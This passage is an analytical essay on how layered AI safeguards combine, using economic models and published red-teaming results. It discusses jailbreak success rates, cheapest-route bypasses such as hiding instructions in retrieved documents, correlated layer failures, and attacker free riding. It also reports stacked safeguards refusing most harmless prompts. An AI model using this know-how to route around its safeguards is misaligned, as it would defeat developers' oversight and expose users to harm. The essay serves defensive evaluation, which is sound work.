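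How much the combination adds depends on the aggregation rule, which neither company specifies. The researchers who test safeguards don't use Hirshleifer's or Varian's rules either. The analysis below, which applies those rules to layers and routes, is therefore an inference from the economic models, not a published result.

### One stack under different rules

Suppose a harmful request has to get past two layers, a classifier and the model's trained refusals. If attacks differ only in strength, each layer stops every attack up to some strength and none above it. Say the classifier stops attacks up to strength 3 and the refusals stop attacks up to strength 8. An attack of strength 6 passes the classifier but fails at the refusals, while an attack of strength 9 passes both. The stack is as strong as its stronger layer, which is the best-shot rule. Removing the classifier would let no more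 attacks through, and improving it would stop no more until it could block attacks stronger than 8.

The result is different if each layer takes its own kind of work to defeat. Suppose an attacker must spend $5,000 to find a way past the classifier and $20,000 to find a way past the refusals, and the work on one doesn't help with the other. Getting past both costs $25,000. If the developer makes either layer $1,000 more expensive to defeat, the total rises by $1,000, so the stack follows the total-effort rule.

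The costs add up only if defeating the refusals and fooling the classifier take separate work. If the method that defeats the refusals also fools the classifier, the attacker pays $20,000 and the best-shot rule applies again. Combining two methods can also cost more than the sum of their separate costs, because a trick that gets past one layer may make the model's answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of quality at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 32 and 49 per cent under two jailbreaks of the kinds that had evaded older classifiers.

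Often an attacker can't tell in advance which attacks a layer will miss. Suppose each of two layers misses 10 per cent of attacks, independently of the other. Then 1 per cent of attacks get past both, and a third independent layer of the same quality would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. Multiplying miss rates is the total-effort rule in the form used for the two firms' shared server, where an effort of 2.30 left a 10 per cent chance of failure and twice that effort would leave 1 per cent. Halving either layer's miss rate halves the miss rate of the stack, so the developer should improve whichever layer costs less to improve.

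The multiplication has to be done separately for each kind of attack. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with invented detection rates. A model refuses 60 per cent of the malicious instructions that users type, an input classifier stops 70 per cent and an output classifier stops 50 per cent, so 6 per cent get through. If the attacker instead hides the instruction in a document that the model retrieves, the input classifier is almost useless because it doesn't check retrieved documents. In that case, the same three layers let 42 per cent through. An attacker who can choose will hide the instruction, so the protection these layers provide depends on how well they stop the kind of attack they handle worst.

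### The cheapest route

These calculations cover a single route to the model. Suppose the two layers costing $5,000 and $20,000 to defeat protect a chat interface, while a programming interface to the same model has one layer that costs $800 to defeat. An attacker who doesn't mind which interface they use will pay $800. Costs add up within a route, but the cheapest route sets the security of the whole system:

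C = min over routes of (the sum of the costs of that route's layers).

This is a weakest link made up of total efforts. The table gives the attacker's cost after several possible changes.

| Change | Cost through the chat interface | Cost through the programming interface | Cheapest way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $800 | $800 |
| Double the cost of defeating the chat refusals | $45,000 | $800 | $800 |
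| Add the $5,000 classifier to the programming interface | $25,000 | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| Give both interfaces the same two chat layers, in place of the $800 layer | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Close the programming interface | $25,000 | none | $25,000 |

A test of the chat interface alone would report a cost of $25,000, about 31 times the true figure. It would also show the doubled refusals as a large improvement, although they make no difference to an attacker who can use the other interface. (A rival company's less protected model can also serve as a cheap route, but the developer can't close that one.)

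Routes to the same model can differ in who may use them. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 with strong safeguards for the public and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Mythos 5 is the weaker route if only the classifiers are counted, but an outsider would first need to take over a partner's account or recruit someone who has one. The access control is therefore itself a layer, and the effort needed to get past it should be included in the total for that route. OpenAI similarly planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, then extend them through a programme for defenders.

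Routes can also lead to different capabilities. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, far below Mythos 5 without safeguards. An attacker who accepts the older model's answer has not reached the capability that the layers protect, so that path doesn't count as an easy route to it.

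### Layers that miss the same attacks

Within a route, the case for stacking usually rests on multiplication, and so on the layers missing different attacks. Correlated failure is the tendency of two layers to miss the same attacks more often than chance would produce. Let p₁ and p₂ be the layers' miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that both layers miss is

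p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both layers would miss if they were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses. If a miss scores 1 and a catch 0, each layer's score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is its miss rate. The covariance is the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation ρ. If both layers miss 10 per cent of attacks, the second term is 0.09ρ.

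| Correlation ρ | Attacks that both layers miss | Reduction compared with one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | none |

When ρ = 0, the stack follows total effort, as in the server example. It follows best shot when every attack that passes the better layer also passes the other. Most real stacks probably lie between the two. At ρ = 0.5, a developer who assumed the layers were independent would expect 1 per cent of attacks to get through, but more than 5 per cent would.

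The failures of two layers can overlap as much as possible even when their correlation is well below 1. If one layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and the other misses 50 per cent, at most 10 per cent can get past both. When that many do, the weaker layer stops nothing that the stronger one misses, yet the correlation is only 0.33.

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard, and each layer misses 82 per cent of those but only 2 per cent of the rest. Each layer then misses 10 per cent of all attacks. Even if the layers are independent within each group, 6.8 per cent of all attacks get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between their misses. An attacker who learned to produce only hard attacks would get past both layers 67 per cent of the time.

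Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured overlaps of this kind among checks on AI agents. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. They examined 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of those. Both missed the same action in 5.2 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The text patterns missed 13.4 per cent. The patterns and one of those two judges both missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent that independence predicts.

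Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the patterns plus a judge to about 2.1, so combining different kinds of check helped much more than adding a second judge. But each layer also has to be effective, and the patterns missed 53 per cent of the actions in a collection they weren't designed for.

Improving a layer on its own can also be wasted effort. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing, the pattern layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any three of the judges had all missed. None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

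### Seven layers around two older models

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used attackers that adapted. They protected two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with seven layers and tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, which they call behaviours. The main experiments used Vicuna, which is easier to attack.

Two of the layers looked for unusual text in the prompt. Two were probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. One probe read it at a middle stage of processing and the other at an earlier stage. A separate guard model checked both prompts and answers. The remaining two were a standing instruction that encouraged the model to refuse, and a system that ran several altered copies of each prompt and took a majority vote on the responses.

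The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it for each layer alone, under two automated attacks. One searched through many candidate prompts. The other used a language model that revised its own prompts, and it tried about a thirtieth as many candidates.

| Layer protecting Vicuna | Success of the search attack | Success of the language-model attack |
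|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Vote over altered copies | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Instruction to refuse | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Probe, middle stage | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Probe, early stage | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Text filter | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Odd-text statistic | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Against the search attack, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. The vote helped a little, and the success rates with the other five layers were statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no protection. A developer who had tested only this attack might have kept the guard and dropped the rest. But the language-model attack got past the guard 19 per cent of the time, and the most effective layer against it was the instruction to refuse, which had no detectable effect on the search attack.

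Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still defeated 81 per cent of the language-model attempts, but this overstates its contribution because 78 per cent failed with no added layer. The attacker searched separately against each layer, so small differences between these figures mean little. The strongest layer varied with the attack, so keeping several layers can make sense even if only one matters on any given occasion.

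#### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about joint failure: whether an attacker can get the same behaviours past each of two layers using a prompt tailored to each, whether the same prompt gets past both, and how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack. The correlation formula applies only to the second question, because it requires both layers to face the same attack. Two layers may fail on the same behaviours but with different prompts, each of which the other layer would have caught.

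For tailored prompts, the 15 pairs of layers that didn't include the guard had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, but these aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search attack three times against Vicuna without any added layers. Successes in one run correlated with successes in another at 0.62 on average, with a range of 0.56 to 0.66 across the three comparisons. The most correlated pair of layers exceeded that average by only 0.026, so any pair's shared failures could reflect the attack's tendency to succeed on the same behaviours twice.

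Much of the correlation came from the behaviours themselves. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily each one could be elicited from the unprotected model, the association fell by 71 per cent. This resembles the example with hard and easy attacks, where layers failed together without sharing a mechanism. The researchers couldn't trace the joint failures to anything the layers had in common, but this doesn't show that the layers were independent.

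In a test of the layers on the same 800 prompts, two had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so the same harmful answers got past both. A high correlation can therefore mean that two layers share a blind spot or that neither is doing anything. Comparing each layer with the unprotected model on the same prompts distinguishes the two cases.

#### Attacking the assembled stack

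Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the strength of the whole stack by counting the behaviours that an attacker had obtained past every layer when attacking the layers one at a time. They then ran the search attack on the assembled stack.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
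| Llama 2, six layers without the guard | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the six layers' success rates on Vicuna would have been even further off, giving 0.14, about a quarter of the measured 0.57. Each rate already includes the model's own resistance to the attack, so multiplying them counts that resistance six times. A multiplicative estimate should instead use the share of otherwise successful attacks that each layer stops.

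The results roughly fit the best-shot model. On Vicuna, the full stack was about as strong as the guard alone, and each of four pairs of layers was about as strong as its stronger layer. The fit isn't exact, because the six layers without the guard did somewhat better together than the best of them did alone. The fit is also partly trivial, because a stack where only one layer blocks anything always performs like that layer.

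#### The cost in false refusals

A layer that stops no attacks can still block harmless requests. If any layer may block a request, a harmless request must pass them all, so adding layers tends to increase false refusals. Two independent layers that each wrongly block 5 per cent of harmless requests together block 9.75 per cent.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With one layer added, it refused between 8 and 39, depending on the layer. If the full stack had refused only the prompts that at least one layer had caused Vicuna to refuse, it would have refused 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no layer had blocked on its own, probably because two of the layers change what the model reads or how it answers, and so change what the other layers judge. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusal.

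When tested one at a time, the layers wrongly refused some of the same requests, so the stack should have lost less usefulness than a stack of independent layers. Independence would have given a rate of 0.81, so interactions between the layers cancelled that entire benefit.

#### Limits of the experiment

Both models are small and old, and each attack consisted of a single prompt. Most layers were set to block only about 1 per cent of ordinary harmless instructions, and a stricter setting might have stopped more attacks. Correlations are also hard to estimate when attacks rarely succeed. On Llama 2 without added layers, the search attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, and the correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide a range for useful comparison. The full seven-layer stack on Llama 2 stopped all 300 attempts. The method is therefore least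 informative about strong safeguards, the kind frontier developers try to build.

The need to attack the assembled stack with methods designed for it is the result that should carry over best. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a 71 per cent success rate for such an attack on a safeguard pipeline that had held earlier attacks to a zero success rate.

### Evidence from newer systems

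Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers that protect much more capable models from requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
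|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Replacing two classifiers with one halved the rate of flaws. The single classifier could compare an answer with its question, while the older output classifier examined the answer alone. So what a layer can examine may matter more than the number of layers. But the numbers of flaws are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four flaws, so finding only one could partly be luck. The systems also protected different models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed during the work.

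In the system with a probe, the probe examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to block. If the probe misses an attack, the classifier never examines it. To a first approximation, both checks have to succeed to stop an attack, as in a chain of independent parts. Two checks that each independently miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 19 per cent in this arrangement, compared with 1 per cent in a stack where either could block alone.

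In exchange, false refusals become much rarer, because the system usually refuses a harmless request only if both checks are wrong. The probe flagged about 5.5 per cent of real traffic, and the system refused 0.05 per cent. If every flag had led to a refusal, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals. The developer can therefore make the probe very sensitive, so that it misses few attacks, and rely on the classifier to clear the harmless exchanges. How the developer connects the two components determines whether their miss rates multiply together or add up.

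Cunningham and colleagues also have evidence on overlap. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, a probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's let fewer attacks through than averaging two classifiers' scores, and took less compute. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of check complement each other. It looks more favourable to probes than Alotaibi and Ahmed's results, in which the search attack completely evaded both probes on Vicuna. But because the 7,000 exchanges came from earlier testing, nobody had tailored them to the combination of probe and classifier.

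OpenAI has reported a large improvement in one layer, the model's trained refusals. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra's refusals held 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of jailbreaks getting past this layer fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a factor of almost five. If the layers are independent, the share getting past the whole stack should fall by the same factor, but the gain is smaller if the classifiers already stopped most of the attacks that Astra now refuses.

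OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the earlier model's safeguards, calling the stack "more than the sum of its parts". If this is read literally as a claim about miss rates, the layers would have to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The card gives a more plausible reason to expect a benefit, which is that one system looks for patterns across conversations that no single exchange would reveal. Such a layer can stop attacks that all the others are bound to miss.

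OpenAI also argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the chain. On this view, the outcome to prevent is a completed attack rather than a single harmful answer. One reliable barrier may then be enough, as in the contests that an attacker wins only by taking every target. But it won't be enough if the attacker can complete that step without the model, for instance by using a public tool or hiring an expert.

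Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's stack of safeguards after researchers at Amazon found a way around them to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this exposed no dangerous ability that weaker models lacked, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. It reports fewer false refusals for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

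SC Media reports that a public bounty programme for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks, though two jailbreaks worked on particular simpler tasks. This is much better evidence about a modern stack than an estimate made by multiplying figures for separate layers, although a released model may face many more attempts. It doesn't show how the layers combine. To measure that, a developer would need to run each attack through every layer, even after an earlier layer has blocked it, and record which layers miss it.

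## Which rule fits a crowd of attackers

A company that releases a model faces many attackers at once. They differ in skill and patience, and they may or may not help one another. Their efforts combine too, and the aggregation rule depends on what they share.

Suppose a jailbreak takes eight hours of work to find, and 1,001 people want one. One of them would spend ten hours searching, and the other thousand would each give up after an hour. If the persistent attacker finds the jailbreak and publishes it, everyone can use it. The crowd is then as strong as its best member, which is the best-shot rule. If people instead divide the search, each trying different ideas and telling the others what failed, eight of the thousand can find it in an hour. Their efforts add up, which is the total-effort rule. If everyone searches alone and nobody shares, the efforts don't combine, and the harm has to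 be counted person by person.

| What the attackers share | People who get a jailbreak | If the persistent attacker leaves | If 1,000 more casual attackers join |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished jailbreak | 1,001 | 0 | 2,001 |
| The search and the jailbreak | 1,001 | 1,000 | 2,001, and sooner |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Making the jailbreak take eleven hours instead of eight would stop the persistent attacker, but it would hardly delay a thousand people who pool their hours.

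Which rule fits also depends on the kind of harm. A dangerous recipe only has to leak once, because whoever gets it can pass it on. A fraudster who wants the model to write new messages every day needs lasting access, so the harm grows with the number of fraudsters who have it.

Jailbreaks also differ in how easily other people can use them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Publishing a jailbreak that only experts can use changes little for everyone else.

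### When every attempt is a matter of luck

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, whoever makes it and whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests to break them, publishes figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that can be used in this calculation. In November 2026 it put the chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra within one attempt at 1.4 per cent for requests for help with chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 76 per cent if q is 1.4 per cent, and 95 per cent if q is 2.9 per cent.

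The formula depends on the total number of attempts, not on how many people make them, so a hundred attempts by one person count the same as one attempt each by a hundred people. This is the total-effort rule in the form used for the firms' shared server. Each attempt adds −ln(1 − q), or 0.0141 here, to a combined effort F, and the crowd succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−F). A crowd's attempts therefore add up even when its members never communicate, provided success depends only on luck. If success depends on skill, and most people would fail however often they tried, the crowd is closer to the best-shot rule.

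As q falls, the number of attempts an attacker needs rises in proportion. Gray Swan's figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons was 5.7 per cent, about four times Astra's. On the formula's assumptions, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 12 attempts on Neon and 49 on Astra. After a thousand attempts, both models would almost certainly have failed.

### Where the formula misleads

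Very different models can have the same average. Suppose 2 per cent of harmful requests break the safeguards 70 per cent of the time, and the rest never do. The average is again 1.4 per cent. But an attacker who needs the answer to one particular request and repeats it 100 times will succeed only if that request is among the vulnerable 2 per cent, so the chance of success is about 2 per cent, not 76.

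Real models probably lie somewhere between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's success probability θ as drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. The chance of success within N attempts is then one minus the average of (1 − θ)^N. The middle column of the table uses a beta distribution with an average of 1.4 per cent, in which most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed fairly often.

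| Attempts at one request | Every request breaks 1.4% of the time | Chances vary from request to request | 2% of requests break 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 40% | 2% |

When attackers repeat one request, the simple formula gives the highest result possible for a given average success rate. If some requests are more likely to work than others, the result is lower, because many of the attempts go to requests that are unlikely to work.

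The variation doesn't matter if the attacker picks a new request at random each time and accepts any success. Each attempt then has an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 76 per cent in all three columns. A crowd whose members want different things is closer to this case than a single person with one goal is. Anyone who quotes a figure for 100 attempts therefore needs to state whether the attempts share a request, a method or an attacker.

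The formula gives the hundredth attempt the same chance of success as the first, but an attacker who learns from attempts that came close can do better than the average suggests.

Some attackers also need more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) separates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do, which is the average of p^k, where p is the success probability of each attempt. An attacker who needs five usable answers in a row to the same request would get them about once in 300 cases if 2 per cent of requests break 70 per cent of the time, but only about once in two billion if every request breaks 1.4 per cent of the time, which is the same average rate. Concentrated weaknesses therefore help an attacker who needs reliable access, even though they make an attacker with one fixed request less likely to succeed at all.

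The figure for q also depends on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent a model the same unchanged requests several times. The success rate was 100 per cent when they checked only for refusal phrases, 50 per cent when another language model assessed the answers, and 42 per cent when they informally reviewed the answers by hand. More attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake, as well as giving the attacker more chances to succeed. A judge that wrongly counts 1 per cent of failures as successes has a 63 per cent chance of reporting at least one success in 100 failed attempts.

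### Skill and luck in large contests

In real contests, attackers' chances of success are far from equal. Gray Swan counts 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke a model. If everyone had had the same 2.8 per cent chance on every attempt, a participant who made 100 attempts would have had a 94 per cent chance of at least one break, and the average participant made over 1,200. The unsuccessful participants must therefore have made very few attempts or been much less likely to succeed with each one.

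These figures are an imperfect measure of skill. Gray Swan counts every message from a user as an attempt, so attempts in the same conversation build on one another, and participants could choose easier or harder models. In the tracker's newest contest, held in November 2026, break rates ranged from 0.3 per cent for the hardest model to 11.4 per cent for the easiest.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another large public contest, in which participants tried to mislead AI agents through the material they read. Here too, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Yet for every AI model, the number of breaks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, which looks like the total-effort rule.

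The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The number of breaks keeps growing as skilled people keep working, but under the best-shot rule only the first shared break matters, and its timing depends on how soon one good attacker succeeds. The contest also gives some evidence that adding attackers doesn't by itself make a model look weaker. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate.

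The time an expert needs is a better guide to the best-shot case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to get past the second's. Both jailbreaks were universal, meaning that each worked across a range of harmful requests. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

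Protection also varies within one model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer's strongest safeguards are therefore weak evidence of how well it protects other categories.

Seven hours is a long time for someone who is merely curious, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but it is little protection if others can reuse what one expert finds. These results are for systems from 2024 and 2025. In the later bounty programme for Claude Fable 5, participants spent an estimated 1,000 hours on attempts without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

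The expert who took ten minutes found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, whereas the system that took seven hours required a new jailbreak. So part of the roughly fortyfold difference reflects work that somebody else had already done, not just weaker safeguards.

### Attackers can free ride too

A published jailbreak is a public good for attackers, because anyone can copy it. Each attacker would therefore prefer that someone else search for one, just as each firm under best shot leaves a shared server to the other.

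Suppose finding a jailbreak takes an attacker seven hours, and each attacker would work up to ten hours to have it. Anyone would search if they were sure that no one else would. But if they can't agree on who should search, each may decide at random, like the players in the earlier example who had no way to choose a protector. The chance that nobody searches is then 49 per cent with two attackers and 70 per cent with a hundred, so a larger crowd would be less likely to produce a jailbreak.

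If a jailbreak were worth only three hours of work to each attacker, none would search for one alone. At least three attackers would have to find one another and share the search.

Free riding among attackers is more likely to delay a jailbreak than to prevent one, because it stops protecting the system once one capable person has their own reason to search. Some people enjoy breaking safeguards or want the reputation from publishing a jailbreak. Others could sell the jailbreak, which makes it a private good again for as long as the buyers keep it secret.

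Once a jailbreak exists, it can work on more than one model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological threats and cyberattacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which studied a large public contest, also found that successful attacks often transferred to other models. An attacker may therefore benefit from someone else's work on a different company's system.

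### When attackers get in each other's way

The crowds so far only help one another or ignore one another. Fultz and Grossklags (2009), in *Blue versus Red*, consider attackers who can also spoil things for each other. They extend the model of protection and insurance to several attackers, each of whom chooses a force aⱼ between 0 and 1. If m attackers strike with equal force, their combined force is

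a = 1 − (1 − aⱼ)^m.

This formula has the same form as the one for repeated attempts. Ten attackers with a force of 0.1 each have a combined force of 0.65, because each additional attack partly hits what the others have already damaged.

Suppose a single defender loses L = 100 in an attack at full force and can buy full protection for b = 50. Protection is worth buying once the attackers' combined force exceeds b/L = 0.5. An attacker with force aⱼ gains aⱼL from an unprotected defender and expects to pay p꜀F = 5 in fines, where p꜀ is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine.

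If the attackers want to avoid provoking the defender, they have to keep their combined force at one half. A lone attacker can use all of it and gain 50. Two attackers can use a force of 0.29 each, thirteen can use 0.052 and fourteen can use 0.048. With fourteen, each gains 4.8, less than the expected fine, so attacking no longer pays. For N defenders, each with L at stake, Fultz and Grossklags put this tipping point at

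m > ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − p꜀F/(NL)).

(The inequality just before it in their paper is the condition under which attacking is still profitable, which is that m is below this value.) In the example, the right side is 13.5. A higher fine lowers it, so fewer attackers can make the attack unprofitable for all of them. More defenders raise it, because each attacker then has more to gain for the same fine.

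This deterrence doesn't last. If all fourteen attackers quit, any one of them could return alone and gain 50 for an expected fine of 5. Some should attack and the others stay away, but each wants to be among those who attack. Fultz and Grossklags compare this to the difficulty defenders have under best shot.

Another problem with the model is that it fines weak and strong attacks equally. Each attacker would therefore earn more by striking harder, as long as the defender doesn't respond, and nothing makes an individual hold back for the sake of the group. Fultz and Grossklags recognise that without coordination, attackers eventually use too much force, and the defenders respond with protection that leaves both sides worse off. They suggest this may explain why some malicious programs removed rival programs from the computers they infected, or limited their own activity so the owners wouldn't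 notice.

A jailbreak creates a similar conflict of interest. If many people use it heavily, the developer is more likely to notice and block it, so those who depend on it want everyone to use it sparingly. This gives whoever finds it a reason to keep it secret, besides the price it might fetch. The tipping point applies to people who need the jailbreak to keep working, such as a fraudster who uses it every day, but not to someone who wants one dangerous answer, because that person gains just as much however many others also get the answer.

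### Testers have to find what attackers will find

Developers can search for weaknesses before attackers do. Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* gives an example of how unequal this race can be. In it, a large program has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, but his day job leaves him only 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of experts and 10 million hours of testing a year.

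Testing uncovers one bug per thousand hours, so Paddy, the attacker, finds one in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian, the defender, finds 100,000, with a 10 per cent chance that Paddy's is among them. Anderson's own figures imply 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance, which strengthens his argument. Brian would need about 230 years to have a 90 per cent chance of finding any particular bug. Although he has 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy, he has to find the specific bug Paddy found, and Paddy can use any bug.

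Anderson adds that Brian would send so many reports that Microsoft, which makes the program, would stop reading them. Attackers can still exploit a known weakness until someone fixes it.

The conclusion depends on the bugs being equally hard to find. Suppose instead that the program has 1,000 bugs that each turn up once in a million hours, and that the rest are practically impossible to find. Paddy still finds his first bug after about 1,000 hours. But in one year Brian has a 99.995 per cent chance of finding any given one of the thousand, so he has almost certainly found Paddy's bug too. As with repeated attempts, this difference can't be seen in the average rate of discovery. Testing works well only when testers and attackers tend to find the same few weaknesses.

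The evidence on AI models is mixed. Jailbreaks that transfer between models suggest that attackers often exploit common weaknesses, which testers should be able to find. But breaks rose steadily in the contest on AI agents, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit. A steady rise would occur in Anderson's program with a million bugs, but also if participants kept exploiting a few weaknesses that nobody fixed during the contest.

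Anderson considers three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage, each with a counterpart in AI. First, perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs a hundred volunteers, or a grey market where he can swap discoveries, but pooling the search in this way restores his advantage. Second, a single fix may remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might if half of them were of one type. A classifier that blocks a whole family of jailbreaks has a similar effect. Third, the part of the system that matters for security could be small enough to check completely. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a model that never learned the dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain data from training can achieve this, though it is unclear how well it works in practice.

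Developers can also make their testers resemble the attackers by paying a crowd. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for developing ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Prizes reward people for disclosing what they find instead of keeping or selling it. Paying the finder also removes the free-riding problem that attackers have, and the defenders benefit from the work.

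### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A risk may remain even if a crowd of testers finds nothing. If the roughly 100,000 attempts in the Fable 5 bounty were independent, and broad jailbreaks occurred at a rate of three per 100,000 attempts, there was a 5 per cent chance that the testers would find none. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 30 broad jailbreaks.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate such risks from much smaller tests. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refused once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

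1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If every request has the same probability, this becomes the formula for repeated attempts. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities. A small test may not include any of them, so Jones and colleagues estimate how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁶ of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have shown no failures at all. (The actual method fits a line to the ten highest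 probabilities in the test, after a transformation that makes this pattern straight.)

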